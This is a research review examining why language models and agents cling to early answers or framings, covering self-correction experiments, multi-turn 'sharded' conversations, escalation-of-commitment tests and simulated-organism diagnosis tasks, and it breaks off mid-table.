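Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The effect was especially large for Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode off, where accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. With reasoning mode on, the model reached 89.4% without any added word. Reasoning models generally had small or even negative blind spots, so a prompt such as "Wait" can help them less on this benchmark.

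The word "Wait" contains no information about the error, so this is strong evidence that the models had an ability they weren't using. It is weaker evidence that adding "Wait" is a good remedy. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so we can't tell from the results how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, but the model also improved on maths problems, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correction.

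The reduction in the blind spot makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. On school maths, the model's recovery rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for its own errors but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for the user's errors. That fall also shrinks the blind spot, because it lowers the denominator. The blind spot after training was 35%, but it would have been 44% if the model had kept its old recovery rate for the user's errors. On the trivial questions, it was 9% and would have been 22%.

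### Errors the models made themselves

The planted errors are often ones the model would never have made. Tsui therefore collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made on their own, in mathematics and factual questions, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

This figure is compatible with the 64.5% because the two measure different things. The blind spot leaves out errors that the model couldn't correct in either position, while the smaller figure is a share of all the errors collected, including the many that the model lacked the knowledge to fix. Tsui calls the smaller figure a lower bound on the errors that the models could have caught. However, some of those errors might have been corrected on any second attempt, since Tsui selected only cases in which the first attempt had failed.

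Judging by the smaller figure, attributing a mistake to someone else will rarely be enough to correct it, at least in small models. Larger models know more and might catch a larger share of mistakes. A wrong framing may also be easier to correct than an error in a hard maths problem, because an agent often knows enough to read "mismatching" correctly but hasn't used that knowledge.

### Does authorship affect the final result?

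Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, used a format closer to an agent's. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning. They repeated it word for word as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in a memory block, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected the claim in none of 30 maths tasks when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but in 87% when a copy also appeared in the memory block. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%.

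Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 percentage points, so the extra copy was not the main factor. General warnings didn't help much. When warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5 72B rejected the claim in 3% of tasks, compared with 17% after the ordinary audit request.

Relabelling the claim had much less effect on the final answers. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. When Chen and colleagues scored only final answers, the differences were at most 17 points and not statistically significant, but with 30 tasks per setting, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On a different selection of tasks, Qwen2.5 72B carried a wrong claim from its own reasoning into its final answer 83% of the time, compared with at most 3% when the claim came from outside. The effect on final answers is therefore still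 uncertain.

Silent recovery is good enough for an arithmetic problem, but it may not be for an agent that has already written files or sent messages based on the wrong claim. An agent that never identifies the error has no reason to go back to those files or messages.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no sign that models defend their own work. Four mid-tier models had to decide whether to accept corrections that a program had verified were right. They accepted about 80% to 85% of corrections to their own drafts, roughly the same share as a model that hadn't written the drafts. When they refused one, they almost always had a reasoned objection. The comparison is imperfect because the other model came from a different family and may have been stricter or more lenient in general.

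These results fit together if authorship matters most when the model has to find the error for itself. Tsui's models had to notice the error and work out the correction. The models that revised drafts were given a specific correction and only had to judge it. Kumaran's advice falls between the two, since it included the alternative answer but no reason for it. If this is right, an agent will benefit more from a concrete alternative reading of its task than from a general request to check its work.

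### Dissonance and escalation of commitment

Several researchers have looked for something like cognitive dissonance in models since Lehr and colleagues reported that writing an essay shifted GPT-4o's opinions. Some use the term for any conflict between a model's answer and new evidence. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence for 12 claims about health. The four models tested differed substantially in how easily the evidence persuaded them, but none gave way on clearly false claims. This is a test of persuasion, and a model could pass or fail it without any motive to be consistent.

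*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate people and gave them decision procedures based on three psychological theories, including dissonance and self-perception. A minimal version without these procedures showed no attitude change in any condition, so in this setting the model produced the effect only when the researchers supplied a theory of it.

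Psychologists call continuing to invest in a failing project escalation of commitment, and dissonance is one explanation for it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked people to invest a company's money in one of two divisions, told them how it had performed, and asked them to invest again. People put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave this task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model first invested $10 million in one of two divisions and later divided another $20 million between them. In a comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows the average amount o4-mini then gave to the division that had received the first investment, over 500 trials in each condition.

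| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini moved money away from a failing division, and slightly more so when the choice had been its own, which is the opposite of what Staw's participants did. It never gave its own failing choice more than $8 million of the $20 million. The small difference between $4.65 million for its own choice and $5.18 million for a predecessor's may not be due to ownership, because only the prompt for its own choice included a warning that its job depended on sound judgment. The prompts also kept the original dates of 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognised a textbook case and given the recommended answer.

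Barkett and colleagues then had o4-mini advise a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials, the model never supported a plan to reinvest in a failing division. But when the division had done well, it supported a plan to move the money elsewhere 86% of the time and a plan to reinvest only 6%. This contradicts its own behaviour as an investor, so it isn't clear what the experiment measured.

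The result was very different when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. Pairs of equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one agent made the decision and the other only advised. If this holds up, it is unsafe to assume that a second agent will correct the first.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, in every trial with pairs, the agents had made the first choice themselves and it had gone badly. No pairs had inherited the choice or seen their division do well, so the experiment can't show that the earlier commitment caused the escalation. The agents might have favoured that division for some other reason, or talked each other into concentrating the money in one place. Second, the reported averages don't add up. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 0.46 under the hierarchy, 0.99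 between equals and 0.49 overall. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73.

In a final study, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than two decades. The character owned stock options tied to the division, feared for his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

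This may measure role-play more than commitment. The model only read that its character had made the earlier choice. The prompt also gave the character financial and personal reasons to support the division, so a writer asked what such a man would do might well give the same answer. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the money, which isn't necessarily what the model would have chosen without the story. A better test would keep the character and his troubles but remove his history with the division.

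*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used that kind of control. It tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of management decisions that differed only in the element meant to trigger a bias. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models. *CogBias* (2026) reports that the study found models recommended continuing a failing project when the prompt mentioned money already spent, even when the expected returns favoured giving it up. The sound decisions o4-mini made when it invested alone may therefore not extend to other models or other ways of posing the problem.

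### From a factual question to a task framing

A researcher can vary authorship alone with short questions, but rarely with records of agents at work, because an agent that chose a framing also saw and did different things as a result. The latitude experiment and its replication give good reason to expect an agent to be too confident in a framing it has already stated. But we can't infer from them how large the effect will be after fifty steps, when the agent may have restated the framing many times and received many observations that bear on it.

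These experiments also give the model information that an agent would usually have to work out for itself. Gemma saw both possible latitudes and was invited to change its answer, whereas the agent with the red block would have to think of the alternative reading itself. The adviser's message stated which answer was supposed to be right, but it is usually less obvious that a tool result concerns the framing. The latitude experiment therefore tests whether a model changes its belief once it has noticed the evidence and understood what it is evidence about, and many agents fail before they reach that point.

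Unlike the latitude questions, the investment task involves money the model has already spent. But the goal of investing for future earnings is clear throughout, so when a division is failing, the model has to change its plan but not its framing of the task.

Some of Tsui's school maths problems come closer to a wrong framing. The errors that GPT-4.1 wrote include calculation slips, bad plans and misunderstandings of the question. A model that continues a solution based on a misunderstanding is working on the wrong task, although the task is short and its full text is still close by. The 64.5% average combines these misreadings with all the other errors, so it doesn't show whether models find their own misreadings as hard to correct as their own arithmetic errors.

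## Simulated conversations in which the task is revealed bit by bit

People often ask a chatbot for something before giving it all the details. If the chatbot answers at once, it has to guess the rest, and later details may prove the guess wrong.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) created a controlled version of this situation by cutting complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, which they call shards. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The others add that the fight is with his sister, then give the number he makes an hour, the number he wants, and the rate at which they melt.

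The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A model that answers before it reads about the melting will probably say three hours. If it then tries to repair that answer, it might reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them. This gives 4.2 hours, which is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. The model has to redo the calculation from the start.

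A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. At each turn it reveals at most one shard, picking the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it slightly. The model under test isn't told that details are missing, and the conversation ends when it answers correctly or the shards run out.

### Five ways to present the same task

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
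| Concat | All the shards in one message, as a bulleted list |
| Sharded | One shard per turn, with the model's own earlier replies in between |
| Recap | A Sharded conversation, then a final message that restates every shard |
| Snowball | One new shard per turn, each time with all the earlier shards repeated |

Concat is the control for rewording. If cutting up an instruction had lost or blurred some of it, models would do badly in Concat too, but their scores there averaged 95.1% of their scores in Full. That figure is high partly because the researchers had excluded any instruction on which Concat scored below 80% of Full in trial runs. Even so, the wording of the shards can't explain a large loss in Sharded. Concat doesn't show the cause, because Sharded both scatters the facts over several messages and puts the model's own replies between them.

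### How much models lose

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs per instruction in each of the Full, Concat and Sharded conditions. This came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse in Sharded than in Full on every task, and the average fall was 39%. The fall is relative, so on average a model kept 61% of its original score. GPT-4.1's results are typical of the stronger models:

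| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two use other scales from 0 to 100. The scoring favoured Sharded. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), the revised version of the paper, explains that the model could answer at every turn and got credit for its best attempt. This version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR and won a best-paper award, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page.

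Spreading a task over several turns doesn't hurt performance in itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the user gave it to them two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. New sentences don't change the translation of old ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. When new information does change the answer, splitting the instruction in two is enough to make results less consistent. For 31 fairly complex instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 points with the instruction in two parts.

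Laban and colleagues separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. Let S be the scores from repeated runs on one instruction. Aptitude A and unreliability U are then

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers average both over all instructions. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its runs across ten instructions. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, both are 90.

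The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from Full to Sharded, while unreliability rose by 112%. The typical gap between a good and a bad run on the same instruction was 50 points, so a model that fails in one conversation has often solved the same problem, from the same facts, in another.

The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user. Unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 3 in Full. Their explanation is that a difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

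### Newer models

In February 2026, Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the fall in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Performance improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The true improvement may be smaller than six points, because the article describes the new comparison as Sharded against Concat, while the original 39% was relative to Full. Relative to Concat, the original fall would have been about 36%.

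A later paper, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026), tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older models, scoring only the final answer in each conversation from 0 to 1. The average score fell from Full to Sharded by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the best score in Full but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so doing well with complete instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will do well with incomplete ones.

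### Early answers and what they leave behind

To look for the cause, Laban and colleagues sorted the transcripts of Python and maths tasks by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Nobody assigned models to answer early or late, so the early answers may have come in different kinds of problems from the late ones. The measure may also be flawed, because a conversation stops as soon as an answer is right. If the researchers measured progress as a share of the conversation's actual length, any first attempt that succeeded would fall in the last fifth.

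A comparison of long and short replies is better controlled, because it sorts ten runs of the same model on the same instruction by reply length. On Python tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. Shorter replies went with higher scores on five of the six tasks. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. This might also explain why two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, since their replies were a third longer on average. But a run that is already going badly could also produce longer replies.

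The length of the answers suggests that they contain leftover guesses. Answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer in Sharded than in Full.

Some of the loss may occur because models neglect the middle of a conversation, not because they guess early. A model can miss a requirement this way without having assumed the opposite. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to the newest documents, compared with 8% to those from the second and third turns.

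### Restating the task helps, but less than starting again

Laban and colleagues tried Recap and Snowball on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss and Snowball between a fifth and a third. Recap is less realistic, since software can't know which of a user's messages will be the last. The 2026 version adds that the recap message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, which a real user might not know. Warning the model in the system prompt that the conversation would probably be underspecified and run over several turns raised scores by only 1%.

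The most informative comparison here, between Recap and Concat, shows that something in the failed conversation still hurt GPT-4o's performance after the user had restated everything. In both, the last message contains every fact the model needs, but in Recap it comes after the failed conversation. Successful conversations had already ended before the recap, so it could only help with the failures, and GPT-4o then solved roughly 43% of those. In Concat, which has no earlier conversation, GPT-4o failed just 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on tasks it had also failed before the recap, it would have solved at least 78% of those tasks from a fresh start.

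### Dropping the model's replies from real conversations

The model's own replies are the most obvious possible cause. Huang and colleagues, whose maths results appeared earlier, also tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each user message again with different amounts of the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

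Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked as well as keeping the full text, and often better. Removing the replies caused a modest drop in quality, and removing the user's earlier messages as well caused a large one. The replies mattered so little partly because 36.4% of later user messages were new requests that made sense without any history. Conversations like these don't require the model to revise anything, so they are much easier than the sharded tasks.

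In one simulated conversation, a user asks GPT-5.2 for code that plots data with UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions. The code uses a setting called "jaccard" to measure the distance between data points. Later the user asks for t-SNE, a similar method. GPT-5.2 writes the new code but keeps the "jaccard" setting, which Huang and colleagues say is incompatible with the t-SNE solver. When they remove GPT-5.2's earlier replies, it writes t-SNE code without the setting.

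The example clearly shows a detail being carried over from the old solution. It is less clearly a case of bad judgment, because the data were still yes/no labels, and a comment in the code gives that as the reason for choosing "jaccard". GPT-5.2 also framed the task correctly, since it understood that the user wanted t-SNE.

An error on one of the sharded maths problems is closer to a wrong framing. John has an 80-foot tree, and the user later explains that John can use 80% of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes 5 planks from each log and sells them for $1.20 each. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has only the height, it treats the tree as a cylinder 10 inches across and calculates its volume. It keeps using volumes in later turns, gets 16.3 logs and 81.5 planks, and answers $97.80. When its earlier replies are left out of the context, it uses lengths and gets 16 logs, 80 planks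 and the right answer, $96.

The error came from the model's arithmetic. It gave the volume as 44.2 cubic feet, when its own figures make it 43.6, and based every later number on the wrong volume. The diameter it had invented didn't affect the result, because it cancels out when one volume is divided by another. But the model's framing had made a simple problem more complicated, which left more room for mistakes. Getting half a plank was also good evidence that something had gone wrong, but the model continued anyway.

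### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

Li and colleagues ran the largest test of whether a model's own replies cause the loss. They took 2,973 finished Sharded conversations, left the user's messages unchanged, and replaced all of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its last reply again.

Removing the model's own words raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, a statistically reliable but small gain of 0.027. The average loss from Full to Sharded across the five models was 0.186, so the removal recovered only about a seventh of it.

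The shorter history doesn't explain the gain. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for a single "Acknowledged" on the same set.

The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on the tasks that call other software but fell by 0.133 on Python tasks. Four of the models improved overall, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 50.9% of failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of successful ones into failures. The counts were closer, at 303 and 195, because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with.

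As in the support-desk calls described earlier, a model may need the content of its past replies. For example, a reply may contain a draft program that is mostly right, or a question that the user answered with "no". If "Acknowledged" replaces the question, the model can't tell what the "no" refers to.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. After each replacement, they replayed the user's remaining messages and had the model write new replies to them. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than in Full. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, a single replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations.

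These percentages can overstate the effect of the replacements. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and each one gave the model another chance to succeed by luck. If simply rerunning a conversation had a 16% chance of success, six reruns would produce at least one success 65% of the time. A conversation that has already failed outright also can't get worse. Luck isn't the whole explanation, though, because when the researchers retested 60 of the strongest effects twice, 43 came out the same way each time.

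Replacing a single reply helped in 31.5% of cases, changed nothing in 57.6% and hurt in 10.8%. Harmful replies were only slightly more common early in the conversation, so a rule such as "delete the first answer" would miss most of them. Li and colleagues also looked for traces of harmful replies in one model's internal activity and found none that held across tasks.

### The rival view: the model misunderstands the user

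Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough and that the problem lies between what users express and what models understand. They split the chance of a good response into two parts:

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{intent}} P(\text{response} \mid \text{intent})\; P(\text{intent} \mid \text{context})$$

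Liu, Zhu and colleagues think models fail at inferring the user's intent from the conversation, rather than at carrying out a given intent. They consider an early guess reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and to avoid evasive answers. In their view, the trouble starts when the user reveals another part of the task without objecting to the guess, and the model takes this as approval.

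They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the user has left out information that no model could recover. That is true in the early turns of a Sharded conversation, but by the last turn the user has supplied everything, and the same models do well when they get the same shards in one message. Missing information therefore can't explain why the final answer is wrong.

The proposed remedy is a mediator, a model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant receives only this request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. The table shows average scores on the four tasks whose answers are marked right or wrong.

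| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered about three-fifths of the loss. The figure of 92.7 is probably an error, since the four scores used to calculate it average 91.1. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the score to only 54.7, and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

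The small gain from "Acknowledged" supports part of this view. If the model's own replies were the main cause, removing them should have restored much more of the lost performance. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its replies, while its "Thinking" version gained 21 points from the mediator. On Python tasks, performance also fell without the replies, while all three models tested with the mediator improved. The mediator must therefore do more than hide the old replies.

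The mediator hides the assistant's earlier replies, since the assistant sees only the rewritten request. Under one of its rules, the mediator must also use only details from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. Its success therefore doesn't show that the replies were harmless. It also doesn't show that a system has to learn how a particular user expresses things, because in Laban's experiment GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four kinds of task when the shards were simply joined in a list, higher than with the mediator's interpretation.

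The two accounts are compatible if scattered facts and old replies each worsen the other's effect. The table below compares how much of the loss each change recovered. The figures come from different models and scoring rules, so only the large differences are informative.

| | Model's replies still in view | Model's replies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts scattered over several messages | Sharded: 0% | "Acknowledged": about 15% |
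| All facts in the last message | Recap: about 50% | Concat: about 93% |

A tea party problem from Huang and colleagues shows how this can happen. The user says that 10 quarts of tea were left over and that four students drank 1.5 quarts each. GPT-5.2 works out that the party began with 4 gallons. The user then says that 16 students each drank 2 quarts. GPT-5.2 replaces the four students with these 16 and answers 10.5 gallons, when the right answer is 12. When its earlier replies are removed, it counts both groups.

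The message about the 16 students is ambiguous, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues would expect, but largely because GPT-5.2 had already given a complete answer, which makes any new figure look like a correction. If the model had waited to answer, the second group of students would have looked like another item on a list.

### Simulated users and facts that always arrive

Laban and colleagues present their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. They checked 200 conversations by hand and judged that errors by the simulated user or the scoring software had affected about 2% of them. The simulation therefore works as intended, but it is designed to imitate an unusual user, who reveals one fact at a time and doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions.

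Laban expects losses with real users to be larger, because people change their minds and misunderstand things. The losses could also be smaller, because a person who sees an answer of three hours may immediately point out that the model left out the melting. The loss was still large when Liu, Zhu and colleagues put the shards in a logical order, so a muddled order doesn't explain it.

The design also makes the model's task easier than an agent's in two ways. First, the opening shard always states the real goal, so the model may fill in details wrongly, but the user never leads it to work on the wrong kind of task. Second, the model gets every missing fact without having to ask. Laban and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so in full only 34% of the time.

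The user in these experiments always supplies the missing facts eventually, so a model could do well by saying "go on" until the user has finished. The user's later messages are also always true, so the experiments can't measure false reversals. Waiting would work poorly for an agent fixing a program while its user is away. The agent has to look for the missing fact itself, and often nothing in the instruction shows that one is missing.

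## Experiments in which agents meet evidence against their first idea

An agent working alone has to find out for itself that its first idea is wrong. Several experiments from 2026 put agents in that position, leaving them to choose which tests to run, which documents to open and whether to ask a question. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check whether an agent came across evidence against a wrong idea and what it did with that evidence.

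### Curing an organism under the wrong diagnosis

The most detailed of these experiments uses simulated organisms. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, explain how they build them. In the standard version, an organism has 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits, such as a "stress index". Each gene has an activity level between 0 and 1, which depends on the other genes:

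$$s_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\beta\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j + c_i + b_i\Big)\Big) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here s is a gene's activity, w is the effect of one gene on another, c is the input from any active signals, b is the gene's own bias and ε is noise. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how steep the function is. The computer repeats the update until the activities settle. The agent doesn't know the formula or the connections, and all the names are invented, so knowledge of real biology doesn't help.

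Each sick organism has one fault: a gene stuck high, a gene stuck low, or a signal that never switches off. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block, boost or dampen genes, or switch on a signal, and then read the three traits. It must then name the faulty part and the kind of fault before it may try a cure, and it can't change this diagnosis later. Without that rule, the agent could find a cure by trial and error and work back to a diagnosis.

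A cure can work even if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose gene A is stuck at a high level and drives up gene B, which raises the stress index. Blocking B brings the index back to normal, even though A stays stuck. An agent that mistook B for the original fault would still see its cure succeed, just as the robot succeeded in grasping and placing the red block.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, by the same team, gives these scores for 20 organisms of medium difficulty. An agent gets half credit for diagnosis if it names the right part but the wrong kind of fault.

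| Model | Diagnosis | Abnormal traits restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |

An agent that does nothing scores 15% on the second measure, because in three organisms the abnormal trait was so close to the healthy range that noise could move it there. This baseline is low enough that the high scores reflect well-chosen cures. The agents understood the task, and their mistakes were wrong beliefs about the organism. The experiment therefore tests how agents revise a hypothesis when they have framed the task correctly.

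### Evidence the agents had and didn't use

The researchers compared each model's longer sessions with its shorter ones and found that 26% of diagnoses were right in the longer sessions and 29% in the shorter ones, so too little experimenting doesn't explain the wrong diagnoses. Missing evidence doesn't explain them either. The team could simulate every possible fault, so it could list those that would have produced the same symptoms in each of the 60 organisms. In 53 of them, the available experiments were enough to identify the true fault.

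The team calls an experiment discriminating if the true fault and a lookalike would give results at least 0.10 apart on some trait. On the organisms with a lookalike that could be ruled out, agents ran at least one discriminating experiment before the diagnosis in 91% of sessions. They then ran a median of 16 more experiments, but only 30% of the diagnoses in these sessions were right.

The agents seem to have found this evidence more by chance than by looking for it. Their choices were discriminating 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choices. On an average organism, ten experiments picked at random would include at least one discriminating experiment nearly nine times in ten. The 91% doesn't measure how often agents held decisive evidence against the diagnosis they went on to give, because an experiment counts if it rules out any lookalike.

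In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways, in experiments 5 to 7. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would, though none was decisive by the researchers' own standard. The agent ran 14 more experiments, named G008 anyway and then cured the organism. The decisive result came in experiment 22, after the agent had locked in its diagnosis, when one trait measured 0.60 rather than the 0.79 expected from a fault in G008.

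Faulty signals provide a clearer case. A signal that is always on can look just like a gene that is always on. To tell them apart, the agent can switch the signal on. If nothing changes, the signal was already on. The prompt listed signals among the possible faults, and Gogleva and colleagues found that agents ran this test in 36 of the 56 sessions in which a signal was at fault. Yet only one session earned any credit for its diagnosis, and it earned only half. An agent may easily pass over a result of "no change" because it looks like a failed experiment. In November 2026, the team added a note that problems in the original software had affected some of its results, so the exact figures may change.

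When agents had pushed the gene responsible both up and down, 71% of their diagnoses were right, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly, so the figures don't show that the extra test causes the success.

### Replaying the evidence with less and less help

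To find out where the reasoning fails, the researchers took one real session for each of 43 organisms and cut it just before the diagnosis. Opus 4.6 had run 42 of the sessions and Sonnet 4.6 had run one. All seven models then read the same records, which had a median of 22 experiments. Two easier probes used single results, most of them from real sessions.

| Probe | What the model reads | Right answers across the seven models |
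|---|---|---|
| 1 | One decisive result, two possible faults and the result each predicts | 97–100% |
| 2, hypothesis wrong | The same, plus a working hypothesis that the result contradicts | 94–100% |
| 2, hypothesis right | The same, plus a working hypothesis that the result supports | 74–100% |
| 3a | The whole record, two possible faults and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
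| 3b | The whole record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| 3c | The whole record only | 37–77% |

Performance drops between probes 3a and 3b. Both use the same record and the same two faults, but 3b leaves out the predictions. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it, but they couldn't reliably work out what each fault would have produced. Guessing would score 50% in 3b, and the models almost never answered "undetermined". Four of them scored between 51% and 58%, which can't be distinguished from guessing on 43 records. The same drop appeared when the team repeated both probes on records from Qwen 3.5.

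Part of the difficulty may come from the probe. To predict the results, a model had to reconstruct some of the network from the record, with only 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. Models might do better with a higher limit.

The working hypothesis in Probe 2 did little harm, since nearly every model gave it up nearly every time the results contradicted it. In this test, models more often abandoned a hypothesis without good reason than kept one they should have dropped. The clearest example was DeepSeek V3, which kept a supported hypothesis in only 74% of cases. When the results fitted both faults equally well, GPT-4o switched to the other hypothesis in 13 of 43 cases, and the other models did so in 5 to 10.

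But the hypothesis was a single line in the prompt. The model hadn't formed it, argued for it or planned experiments around it. Probe 2 therefore tests whether a model can drop an assigned hypothesis, which may be much easier than dropping one it has worked on for 20 steps.

The results for Opus 4.6 allow a rough test of that harder case. In its live sessions on the 43 organisms, it named the right fault 58% of the time. In Probe 3c, it read a neutral log of almost entirely its own experiments, with its reasoning removed, and again scored 58%. If its earlier reasoning had kept it on wrong ideas, removing that reasoning should have raised its score. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the margin of error is about 14 points and the tight limit on answer length could have hidden a gain.

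The other models often did much better in the replay than live, with Qwen 3.5 rising from 26% to 77%. That could be because Opus had chosen better experiments, or because Qwen's own reasoning was no longer in its context.

### Searches that don't reach the counter-evidence

The organisms return numbers that an agent has to interpret, but another experiment used plain text as evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents answer questions about invented facts by searching small collections of short documents. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records name Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later records name Maren Corvane.

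In the control condition, the user only asks the question. In the other condition, the user also says they think the answer is Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The agent can make eight tool calls. One tool searches by keyword and shows up to three titles with short snippets, and the other opens a document. Xiao and Yu could therefore distinguish three failures: the search never returns a document that supports the right answer, the agent doesn't open one, or the agent opens one and still answers wrongly.

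The table shows the results on about 200 questions. "Found" means at least one document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results. The last column is the share of agents that still gave the suggested wrong name after opening such a document.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found: no hypothesis | Found: wrong hypothesis | Opened: no hypothesis | Opened: wrong hypothesis | Wrong name after opening |
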